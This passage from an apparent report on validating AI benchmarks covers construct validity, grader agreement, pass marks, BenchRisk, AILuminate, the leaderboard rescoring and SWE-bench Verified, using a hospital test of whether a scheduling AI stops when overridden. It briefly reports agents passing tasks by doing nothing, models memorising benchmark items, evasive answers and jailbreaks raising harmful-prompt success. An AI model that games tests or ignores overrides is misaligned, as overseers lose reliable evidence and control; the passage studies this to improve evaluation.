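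They also found that 53.4% of articles gave some evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer articles made the comparisons a validator would want, either with other benchmarks on similar subjects (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). The earlier figure of 16.0% for articles that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests comes from the same coding.

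These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently coded 46 of the papers agreed only moderately (mean kappa 0.524). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released outside the conferences. Still, if most of the benchmarks reviewed had a settled definition and strong evidence, coding errors of that size would be unlikely to hide it.

### Items that cover the construct

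A benchmark's items are a sample from all the items its developers could have written. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score does not predict how well it performs with large numbers.

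The hospital should begin by listing the situations in which managers override the schedule, such as when an emergency patient arrives, a surgeon falls ill, two managers give conflicting orders, or someone cancels an instruction halfway through. Each situation needs enough test items, and rare but dangerous ones need more than their frequency alone would warrant. If the 200 scenarios all involve a clear order from one person, they leave out the cases most likely to go wrong.

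Labels are a poor guide to what a benchmark covers. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 benchmarks for items matching a plain description of a use. For the use "writing programming functions", most of the retrieved items were in Python, and models ranked differently on different subsets of the items. A company that writes code in another language could easily pick the wrong model.

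Validators should also check whether a useless system can pass. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Oversight tests are especially prone to this problem because a system that never acts never resists an override. They therefore need scenarios in which the system should keep working, such as when it receives an instruction from someone with no authority over the schedule.

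### Graders who agree

If two qualified graders often disagree about the same answer, the score depends on who did the grading. A script like the one in the invented test always gives the same answer the same score, so the validator has to check whether several experts would independently write the same answer key.

*Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. The author chose the papers to cover known problems, so the share is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The paper also recommends minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure described earlier: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety and fairness scores, and 0.80 for scores that decide on deployment or compliance. The two higher values are the author's own proposals, and 0.79 is not meaningfully different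 from 0.80, but readers can still use the minimums to judge reported agreement. The legal experts in AIReg-Bench had an alpha of 0.651, which is below all three.

Agreement among graders is not enough to validate an evaluation. Many agent tests use a language model to play the customer or colleague, and *Measurement Without Validity* reports an experiment in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users also asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. If the hospital tests its system against simulated managers who politely explain every override, graders could agree on every transcript without learning how the system responds to a tired manager who types "no, stop".

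### Related and unrelated measures

The next step is to compare the test's scores with other scores. *Convergent validity* means the scores correlate with other measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* means they correlate less with measures of different constructs. If the oversight test ranks models in the same order as a reading test, it is probably measuring reading ability.

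The September 2026 study of 56 benchmarks by Desai and colleagues is the broadest attempt at this step so far. They grouped the benchmarks under 11 labels according to what the developers said each one measured. Four labels were for capabilities such as reasoning, and seven were for safety properties such as refusal. They ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. They excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together, and four more because the results were too sensitive to the format of the answers. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

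They had four main findings:

1. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative.
2. Capability labels did not separate. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, and only summarisation stood apart.
3. Design sometimes mattered more than subject. When the researchers compared benchmarks that use a language model as the grader with all the others, a shared grading method strongly predicted agreement between two benchmarks (a coefficient of 0.53), and a shared label did not (−0.06).
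4. Some benchmarks fitted another label better than their own. BBQ, discussed earlier, is one of them.

DecodingTrust-Fair is another example of the fourth finding. It gives a model a person's age, education, race, gender and other attributes, asks whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and compares the answers across groups. Its rankings were more strongly related to knowledge benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, by 0.14 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24). The researchers suggest that a model that knows more about real income gaps may reproduce them in its guesses and so get a worse fairness score.

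Desai and colleagues did not rule out another explanation for the second finding. Strong models tend to do well at everything, and this alone can make reasoning and knowledge look alike. They could have removed the effect of general ability statistically, but left this to future work. The first finding is only a reason to look more closely. The method can detect a real distinction, however. As expected, models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal such as OR-Bench.

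The third finding casts doubt on validating one multiple-choice test against another. Two oversight tests with four options per item may agree because they share that format. The hospital's developer should therefore check that its test agrees with a measure in a different format, such as staged overrides, and that this agreement is stronger than the test's agreement with a multiple-choice reading test.

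The study took about 1,050 hours on H200 graphics processors, but the developer of a new benchmark does not have to repeat all of it. Desai and colleagues published their models' answers and scores, so the developer can run the new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the results with the published ones.

### New items and real use

Two questions remain about prediction: whether scores hold up on new items of the same kind, and whether they predict anything outside the test.

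The classic experiment on the first question is the ImageNet study described earlier, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original researchers' steps for building the test. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, paid crowd workers to check the labels, and selected 10,000 images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but the models kept their order. The best model on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

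Each additional point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 additional points on the new one. If developers had merely tuned their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) supports this but attributes most of the drop to bias in how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets by using the share of crowd workers who confirmed each label. Because only about ten workers had judged each image, some of the new images looked clearer than they were. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, even though those coins are still fair. After correction,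 only 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 (±1.0) points in the average drop remained unexplained, so the old scores overstated accuracy by much less than the original result suggests.

If a regulator had required 75% accuracy on ImageNet, at least 30 models would have passed on the old images and none on the new ones, even though researchers had taken care to make the new test as hard as the old one. A small error in matching the two tests had little effect on how the models ranked, but it would have reversed every one of those passes.

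Testing a model on new photographs of the same kind is still very different from using it in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Researchers seldom check how well benchmarks predict such outcomes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) aims to do so for tests of common sense, and describes their relation to performance on more realistic tasks as insufficiently studied. It also examines whether a benchmark has *incremental validity*, meaning that it adds information beyond a model's general capability. The hospital should check this too, because the oversight test is redundant if a general capability score predicts override failures just as well.

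*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which an evaluation should measure how using the AI changes people's results, track that change over time, and report it separately for different users and settings. The hospital would compare cancelled operations and delays before and after it introduces the system, separately for day and night shifts. This is the right evidence for deciding whether the system is worth having, but the hospital can collect it only after patients have been exposed to the system.

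### The pass mark and its errors

Even when a test predicts behaviour well, someone has to choose the score at which a system passes, and every choice lets through some bad systems and rejects some good ones. Salaudeen and colleagues note that a claim can be invalid even when the property is measured perfectly, if the threshold does not suit the context or the consequences of a mistake.

In a hypothetical example, 100 scheduling systems take the oversight test and then run in hospitals for a year. Twenty fail seriously, meaning that they continue after an override and disrupt an operation.

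| Test result | Failed seriously in use | Sound in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Passed | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The test flagged 12 of the 20 systems that failed (60%) and 16 of the 80 sound ones (20%). The failure rate was 43% among flagged systems, 11% among those that passed the test, and 20% across all 100. The test is informative, since flagged systems were almost four times as likely to fail as those that passed. But a pass does not guarantee a buyer that a system is sound, because 8 of the 72 systems that passed the test still failed.

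The 11% failure rate among systems that pass the test also depends on how common failures are. If the test worked equally well on 1,000 systems of which only 50 would fail, 20 of those 50 and 760 of the 950 sound systems would pass the test, so 2.6% of the systems that passed would fail. If half of all systems would fail, the figure would be 33%. A vendor therefore can't apply the 11% to another market without finding out how often systems fail there.

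A stricter pass mark would catch more failures at a price. Suppose it flagged 18 of the 20 bad systems but also 40 of the 80 sound ones. Only 2 of the 42 systems that passed would then fail, or about 5%, but half of the sound systems would be rejected. Let a missed failure cost *k* times as much as a needless rejection. The total cost is 8*k* + 16 under the first mark and 2*k* + 40 under the second. The stricter mark is better when

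8*k* + 16 > 2*k* + 40, which means *k* > 4.

If a disrupted operation is more than four times as bad as rejecting a good supplier, the hospital should choose the stricter pass mark. A company that uses the same test to schedule meeting rooms should probably choose the laxer one. The right mark can't be determined from the test items or the grader, so the validation report has to state who chose it and how bad they judged each kind of error to be.

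In the example, all 100 systems went into use, including the 28 that the test had flagged. In practice, hospitals would reject most flagged systems, so nobody would find out how many of those would have been sound. Validators can get around this by running flagged systems alongside the real schedule without carrying out their decisions. The 11% is also uncertain because it is based on only 72 passes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 20%.

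### When the evidence expires

Evidence about one use of one version of a model goes out of date. A model update, a new version of the hospital's software or a different staffing pattern can each mean that the score no longer predicts the model's behaviour. The validation report should list these events and require new evidence after them. ISO/IEC 17025 similarly requires laboratories to validate a standard method again when they use it outside its intended scope.

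Tests can also become saturated, meaning that the top models' scores become hard to tell apart. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a 2026 study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old. An expiry date based on age alone would therefore miss many saturated tests. Checking whether a test still separates current models would work better.

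People often keep using tests that no longer distinguish between models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of toxic language. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but it was still widely used after 2024. The paper proposes publishing every item, answer and score, because an average cannot show whether a rise comes from better models, leaked questions or items that have become too easy. It presents a collection of 10.7 million item-level responses from 444 models.

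Using a test also changes what it measures, which is one reason Messick wanted validators to look at consequences. Once the hospital publishes its pass mark, suppliers have a reason to train on similar scenarios. Scores will rise, and the 60% detection rate from the invented study may no longer apply. Keeping some items secret helps the hospital notice this training, since a system tuned to the public items will usually do worse on the secret ones.

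### BenchRisk: rating the safeguards

Few buyers can work through all these steps for every benchmark. BenchRisk is meant to save them work by scoring how well a benchmark guards against known problems. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the documentation of 26 benchmarks to list 57 ways a benchmark could mislead a decision-maker and 196 measures to counter them.

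Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case. Countermeasures reduce one or both, and the benchmark earns points for the risk they remove. For example, the failure "developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times" has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts runs. The researchers judged that this lowers the likelihood to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has no such restriction, so it earns no points for this failure.

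The researchers add up the points in five categories and convert them to a scale on which 100 means that the benchmark has removed all known risk. These are the results for five of the 26:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
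| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| AIR-Bench | 4 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 34 |

Longevity is the weakest category by far. Apart from AILuminate and ARC-AGI-Private, which both use secret material, no benchmark scores above 28. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the goals of academic researchers, who publish their data so that others can repeat the work. Secrecy protects a test from being trained on, but it also stops outsiders from checking the items, so a high longevity score comes with less of the other evidence a validator needs.

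The numbers depend on the team's judgement, since it estimated the severities and the effect of each countermeasure. When five members separately scored BBQ, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.53. Members of the team helped develop three of the benchmarks, which they disclose. One of these, AILuminate, came first, but the other two, BBQ and an early version of AILuminate, did not do especially well. A bigger concern is the plan to let developers score their own benchmarks without having to provide evidence.

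A benchmark can also get a high BenchRisk score while measuring the wrong thing. BBQ has the seventh-highest score for correctness, although its rankings fit reasoning better than bias. BenchRisk gives credit for precautions, such as having the developers write all the prompts themselves, but it does not compare a benchmark's results with anything else. A buyer can avoid a benchmark because of a low score, but a high score can't replace comparing the benchmark's results with other tests and with behaviour in use.

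### Errors in the audits themselves

The people who check a benchmark can make mistakes too, and their mistakes are harder to notice. In *Auditing the Audit* (July 2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang reported the errors they had made while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small open models. They used a common kind of audit that edits the test items. A benchmark looks sound if its score changes when an edit alters an item's meaning, but not when it alters only something like formatting.

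Several of their results looked fine and were wrong:

- One edit changed the labels of the answer options, but the program that built the final prompt ignored it. On two benchmarks the "edited" items were identical to the originals in every case, so the models seemed unaffected by the change.
- CrowS-Pairs contrasts a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. The software treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness when the model in fact preferred the stereotype almost every time.
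- On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the software could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. Formatting edits changed how many answers it could read, which looked like a change in the model's truthfulness.
- While repairing an earlier error, the researchers introduced a new one. The scorer for ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text, looked for its two answer words among the 50 likeliest next words, usually found neither, and fell back on the more common answer. Formatting then had exactly zero effect.

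They caught the last error only by looking at the raw probabilities for individual items, and an outside reader would have seen a perfectly stable benchmark.

Li, Fan and Zhuang drew up six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. They include confirming that edits reach the model, that the original score beats guessing, and that the auditor knows whether a good model should react to a given edit. The last check matters on BBQ, where one model's answers did not change at all when the researchers swapped the demographic groups. This could mean that the model was fair or that the test was broken. The model's accuracy was 34% on questions with three options, so it may have been guessing.

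None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks. This result means little, because two of the checks were still only proposals and no combination could have passed them. The study shows that ordinary programming mistakes can produce publishable evidence of validity, but it covered only two models, with 200 items per benchmark, so it can't show how common such mistakes are in other audits. The researchers ask auditors to publish a log of every error they found, with the wrong number, the fix and how much the result changed. Without such a log, a regulator can't tell whether the auditors found no errors or didn't look for any.

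### Speed and the size of the claim

An obvious objection to validating evaluations this way is that it takes too long. A study that follows 100 systems for a year will describe models that their developers have since replaced. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes the same tension between speed and quality in writing test items. People write better items but slowly and at high cost, while language models write them quickly, though researchers have questioned their quality. A developer may therefore reasonably prefer an imperfect score now to a validated one next year.

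Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the amount of evidence needed should depend on how far a claim goes beyond what was measured. Their example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Someone who claims only that a model answers such questions accurately has to show that the items cover the three subjects well and that the result holds for other questions of this kind. Claiming that the model has general reasoning abilities requires far more evidence. An imperfect test can therefore still be useful if people limit their claims to what it supports.

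Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence works well for developers, who can choose what to claim. It helps a hospital or a regulator less, because the decision they face determines which claim they need. "The model matched our answer key on 92% of written scenarios" is well supported and can be ready in an afternoon, but it does not show whether the system will stop. Narrowing the claim achieves nothing if people then make the same decision as before.

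However, part of the work carries over from one model to the next, because the definition of an override, the list of situations and the experts' agreement on the answer key do not depend on which model is tested. Mainly the link between scores and behaviour needs checking again, and a validator can do this on a sample of new systems.

The hospital may not need the written test. By the earlier arithmetic, roughly 380 staged overrides without a failure would support its claim of 99 in 100, and running 20 a day on a copy of the schedule would take 19 days. The staged cases would have to resemble real ones, and the hospital would have to repeat the exercise after a major update. But the exercise would measure the behaviour the hospital cares about, and it would be far quicker than following 100 systems for a year to find out whether the written test predicts that behaviour.

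## Why a pre-release or helper version does not count as validation

"Pre-release helper version" is an informal term for an early release of a benchmark, or of the tools for running it, that developers publish for trial before anyone has tested whether the benchmark measures what it is meant to. It covers alpha datasets (rough first drafts), beta datasets (later drafts for a wider group of users), scoring scripts, practice tests and self-assessment checklists.

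Suppose the developer of the invented oversight test puts it online as "v0.5 beta", and fifty people run it within a week. They show that the code runs on their machines and that the script can read the models' answers, and some send useful comments on badly worded items. But nobody has staged an override, so the hospital knows no more than before about whether its scheduling system will stop.

The developer may also have written software tests, such as a check that the script reports 92% when 184 of 200 choices match the key. Passing these tests verifies the code, but validation still has to be done.

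### MLCommons v0.5 and its limits

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, released version 0.5 of its first safety benchmark in April 2024. The benchmark tested whether chat systems give harmful answers in seven categories, such as violent crimes and self-harm. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* that it "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems". They published it to show their approach and collect comments, and they withheld the names of the 13 models they had tested. They warned that a good result would show only that the test had found no weakness.

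The grader's results show that the warning was necessary. Llama Guard, a language model that flags unsafe text, served as the grader and flagged 27,045 of 560,170 responses (4.8%). Three annotators then checked 660 flagged and 660 unflagged responses. By majority vote, they judged only 54.2% of the flagged responses to be unsafe, along with 13.3% of the unflagged ones.

The 13.3% matters more, because there were about twenty times as many unflagged responses as flagged ones. If both rates held for the whole collection, about 86,000 responses (15%) would have been unsafe, and the grader would have caught only one in six of them. Vidgen and colleagues put the grader's overall accuracy at 85.6% and considered that sufficient for v0.5. But on the same assumption, a grader that labelled every response safe would have been right about 85% of the time. These estimates are rough, because the researchers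 spread their sample across models and hazards instead of drawing it at random.

### What v1.0 changed

MLCommons launched v1.0 in December 2024 under the name AILuminate, as AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe a substantially different test:

| | v0.5 | v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories tested | 7 | 12 |
| Prompts | 43,090 built from templates, all public | 24,000 from three suppliers, half of them confidential |
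| Grader | Llama Guard | A confidential group of several models |
| Results | Anonymous | Named systems |
| Stated purpose | Comments on the method | Decisions such as whether to release or buy a system |

Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. People also rated a small share of the responses to check the grader, and the researchers used the grader's error rates to calculate an error band around each score. They concede that a band can span more than one grade.

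The grader was tuned to avoid passing unsafe answers, so it often flags safe ones. This matters less for most grades, because AILuminate compares each system with a reference built from two small open models, and the grader is too strict with those as well. But the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit of 0.1% violating responses, or 12 in 12,000. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 500, it would find 24 violations in a perfectly safe system.

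All this evidence concerns the prompts and the grader. Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help non-technical people answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" To answer that, buyers would also need evidence that the grades predict what happens with their own users. AILuminate tests single exchanges with people who know few ways around safeguards. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. Ghosh and colleagues restrict the results to specific hazards and uses, and write that no evaluation system can guarantee safety.

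McGregor and colleagues' BenchRisk ratings give some idea of how much better v1.0 is, with an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 41 for v0.5. Longevity rose from 21 to 75 and consistency from 36 to 81, but comprehensiveness rose only from 48 to 51, even though v1.0 covers five more hazards. Some of the raters had helped to develop both versions. An appendix to the v1.0 paper also contains a questionnaire on the precautions the project had taken. Ghosh and colleagues call it the "pre-release version" of a tool for rating benchmarks, so part of the documentation for v1.0 was itself a helper version.

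Results from v0.5 and v1.0 are not comparable. A system with 3.5 times as many violations as the reference would have received the second-worst grade under v0.5 but receives the worst, "Poor", under v1.0. The overall grade in v0.5 was the lowest grade in any category, whereas v1.0 pools all the responses. Both versions' rules require anyone who publishes a result to give the version number and declare results from retired versions obsolete.

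MLCommons has since reused the v0.5 label for a draft benchmark of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Its grader passes 17.1% of violating answers and flags 29.7% of acceptable ones. At those rates, a system that never broke the rules would appear to break them 29.7% of the time. In its Q&A on the draft, MLCommons calls these error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". Asked whether companies can use the benchmark for regulatory compliance, it replies that v0.5 is a draft for validating the method, but that the framework "is designed to support compliance documentation". A compliance officer could easily quote only the second half of that answer.

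### Practice tests and official tests

Developers can run AILuminate on their own systems before submitting them. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide to the benchmark, the online practice test has 12,000 prompts, uses the same private grader as the official test and gives "a very close approximation" to its result. But developers may use the practice results only internally. To publish results under the MLCommons name, they must use the official test, which has confidential prompts.

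A practice score may be almost as precise as an official one, but an outsider can't tell how many attempts came before it. Suppose a developer runs the invented oversight test on 20 versions of a model, each of which would match the key 88% of the time in the long run. The standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200), or 2.3 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best version will score about

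88 + 1.87 × 2.3 ≈ 92%.

The developer could publish the 92% without improving anything. Similar versions tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a developer who also trains on the practice prompts can raise the score much further.

The official test reduces both problems. Developers can't train directly on prompts they haven't seen, and those who advertise a result aren't allowed to change the system's weights, instructions or safety features afterwards. MLCommons can permanently ban a system for rule violations. An official result is still a benchmark score and has all the limits that Ghosh and colleagues list.

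Anyone can download a demo version of the benchmark with 1,200 prompts, but the two descriptions of the benchmark disagree about where these prompts come from. MLCommons' guide describes them as a 10% sample of the official test, whereas Ghosh and colleagues write that they come from the practice set. If the guide is right, a tenth of the official test is public.

### The Agentic Product Maturity Ladder

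MLCommons has gone further for agents and made the difference between a trial and usable evidence part of the design. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, distinguish a *research benchmark*, which people build for scientific inquiry or to improve models, from a *product benchmark*, which is meant to inform people how reliable an agent is for a particular purpose. An agent climbs the ladder separately for each task:

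| Level | What people may conclude about the agent |
|---|---|
| R0: Research grade | It may be capable of the task |
| R1: Capable | It can do the task in usual circumstances |
| R2: Bounded | It will not act outside its intended task |
| R3: Confidential, controlled, robust | It protects confidential information, its user can control it, and it copes with unusual situations |
| R4: Secure | It resists attackers, and they can't use it to do harm |
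| R5: Reliable | It behaves consistently and helpfully |

R0 rests on existing research benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues argue that a low score on one is good evidence that an agent can't do the task, but a high score is weak evidence that it can, because the agent may have exploited a quirk of the test. In their fictional example, the makers of an agent called InventoryAI train it on the research benchmark for managing a small shop's stock. It does well on that benchmark but fails an independent test of the same task at R1. Real agents have also scored points without having the ability being tested, such as those mentioned earlier that passed 38% of airline-booking tasks by doing nothing.

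In December 2025 the researchers looked at four tasks and judged that no agent did well enough at three of them (airline booking, retail orders and telephone support) to justify building an R1 benchmark. They counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded four times in a row, which an agent with an independent 90% chance each time would do 66% of the time. The fourth task, running a vending machine, might have been ready for an R1 benchmark. They knew of no benchmark that met MLCommons' requirements above R0, so the higher levels were still a plan. Agents have improved a great deal in the year since, but a better score at R0 only justifies building the R1 benchmark.

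The hospital's question about overrides belongs to R3, since a "controlled" agent must let its user interrupt or veto any action. Under the ladder, nobody would build that test until agents had reached R1 and R2. This order saves effort, because few people would buy an agent that can't do the job, but it leaves a vendor with an excellent R0 score for scheduling without any evidence from the ladder about overrides. McGregor and colleagues published version 0.1 as a trial release to get comments on the framework.

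They trust research benchmarks too much when they treat low scores as safe to rely on. A test can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones, and a software fault that makes it do so can go unnoticed for months.

### The rescoring of 3,751 models

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked openly available models and was the most used ranking on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. One of its tests, MATH-Hard, had 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. Models had to end each answer with a sentence in a fixed format. A script then extracted the result from that sentence and compared it with the answer key.

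*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) explains that the leaderboard's scoring script had marked many correct answers wrong. Some models put their final answer in a box instead of in the required sentence, so the script couldn't find it. The script also treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3. In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the script and regraded all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024.

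The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points, but the error varied widely between models. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. The top 20 in mathematics changed almost completely. In the overall ranking, some models climbed 200 places or more, although the top four stayed the same.

The old scorer would have passed software tests written from its specification, because the specification required the set sentence. But the score measured both mathematical ability and how well models followed a format, so a company that picked a model by its rank might have chosen one that was worse at mathematics.

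### "Verified" and "v1.0"

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix reported faults in open-source software. The word "Verified" in "SWE-bench Verified" is reassuring, and it refers to a real review of the benchmark's problems. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. For the next year and a half, companies reported their scores on this set when they released new models.

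On 23 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. About a third had tests that required a particular solution, such as a function name not given in the problem. Almost a fifth had tests for features not described in the problem.

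The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hard for o3, and the share in the whole set is probably much lower. That is still 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

Some models had also memorized some of the problems. OpenAI used one model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three reproduced details of some of them. Gemini produced the description of one problem and the exact code change from only the problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the test by the outside evaluator Epoch AI, now carries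 the label "Flawed".

OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal when it was new, which is plausible. The engineers' review was evidence about the problems in 2024, and it could not keep the answers out of later training data. The engineers also missed dozens of faulty tests, even though three people had looked at each problem.

A version number is weaker evidence still. The software package behind HUMMBL Governance Bench has reached v1.0.0, which the HUMMBL release notes describe as a promise of stable interfaces, full documentation and 25 example scripts. This matters to programmers because other software that uses the package will keep working, but it has no bearing on whether the benchmark's scores measure good governance. HUMMBL also labelled the benchmark itself v1.0, despite the gaps in coverage described earlier.

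HUMMBL is more careful about its self-assessment service, which checks things like audit logs and the consistent use of governance terms. It tells customers that the service offers no formal certification and is not a legal conformity assessment, and that HUMMBL is not a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out such assessments. The completed checklist records what a customer believes about its own system, which may be a useful start for an auditor.

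### The case for releasing early

Releasing a benchmark before it is perfect is still useful, because a small team can't foresee every way in which thousands of models will phrase an answer. Users found the fault in the mathematics scorer, or at least its symptoms, and Hugging Face traced it after noticing that Qwen models scored far below their developers' own figures. Earlier, in *About GSM8K Scores*, a user named Weyaxi asked why some results on a test of school mathematics were rising, and a member of the leaderboard's team answered that the community had helped find a bug affecting about 150 models. MLCommons likewise used comments on v0.5 to develop v1.0.

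But public trial is better at finding errors that make scores too low, as in both leaderboard cases, than errors that make them too high. Developers complain when a correct answer is marked wrong, but they have little reason to complain when a wrong answer is marked correct, and may not even look for such errors. In a safety test, a score that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low. If the key to the oversight test gave credit for an evasive answer, the developers of evasive models would be the least likely to report it. A long public trial without complaints is therefore weak evidence that a safety score is not too high.

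Publishing the items also shortens a benchmark's useful life, as the BenchRisk longevity scores suggest. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged this drawback when they released all the v0.5 prompts so that people could criticise them. A developer can get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing one set of items for trial and keeping another private for the measurement, as AILuminate does.

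### Records that turn a trial into evidence

The developer of the oversight test can use what it learned from the beta if it keeps the right records. It should first freeze the items, answer key, script and settings under a version number. Otherwise, two hospitals may unknowingly compare scores from different versions of the test. In the forum thread *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran the latest evaluation code on one of Nvidia's mathematics models, could not get the posted result, and had to ask which version of the code the leaderboard had used. The developer can still improve the test after freezing it, but each improvement needs a new version number.

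A change log then has to record what changed, why, and how much the scores changed. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, an essay on the Hugging Face case, recommends keeping every result linked to the version of the scorer that produced it, even after a correction. If a model's oversight score rises from 85% to 92%, a buyer can then check whether the model improved or the developer corrected the scoring key.

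Comments from the trial will have shaped the test items, and models may have learned those items, so the frozen version also needs a test on new data. Someone other than the original writers could produce 100 new scenarios from the same specification and keep them secret. If models score much lower on these, the developer has to find out why, as researchers did with ImageNet.

The developer must also state the intended use. Vidgen and colleagues did this well, even for a benchmark they told people not to rely on. They specified an adult chatting with a general assistant in English, and warned that good results would not automatically carry over to therapy or financial advice. A developer could be equally specific by writing "scheduling operating theatres with one manager on duty" instead of "supports AI governance".

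Finally, somebody with no stake in the result should check the frozen test against that use. OpenAI deserves credit for auditing its own benchmark, but the audit came 18 months after release, when companies had already cited its scores in announcing many models. For the oversight test, an outside checker could stage overrides on a few high-scoring and a few low-scoring systems and publish the results whatever they are. The checker should also read a sample of the answers the script marked correct, because nobody will have complained about those.

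## How compliance certification works and what a certificate says

Suppose the vendor of the scheduling system wants a certificate to show to hospitals. Certification starts from written requirements, so the 92% test result matters only if those requirements call for the test. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes an independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification, so an evaluation alone is not enough.

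### From written requirements to a certificate

The requirements usually come from a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations manage AI. A *scheme* adds the rules for checking them, such as who may collect the evidence, who decides, and how long the result lasts. For ISO/IEC 42001, most of these rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to every body that certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces many clauses of both.

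The vendor first signs a legally enforceable contract with the certification body and proposes a scope. It also writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it has chosen to apply. The certification body must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

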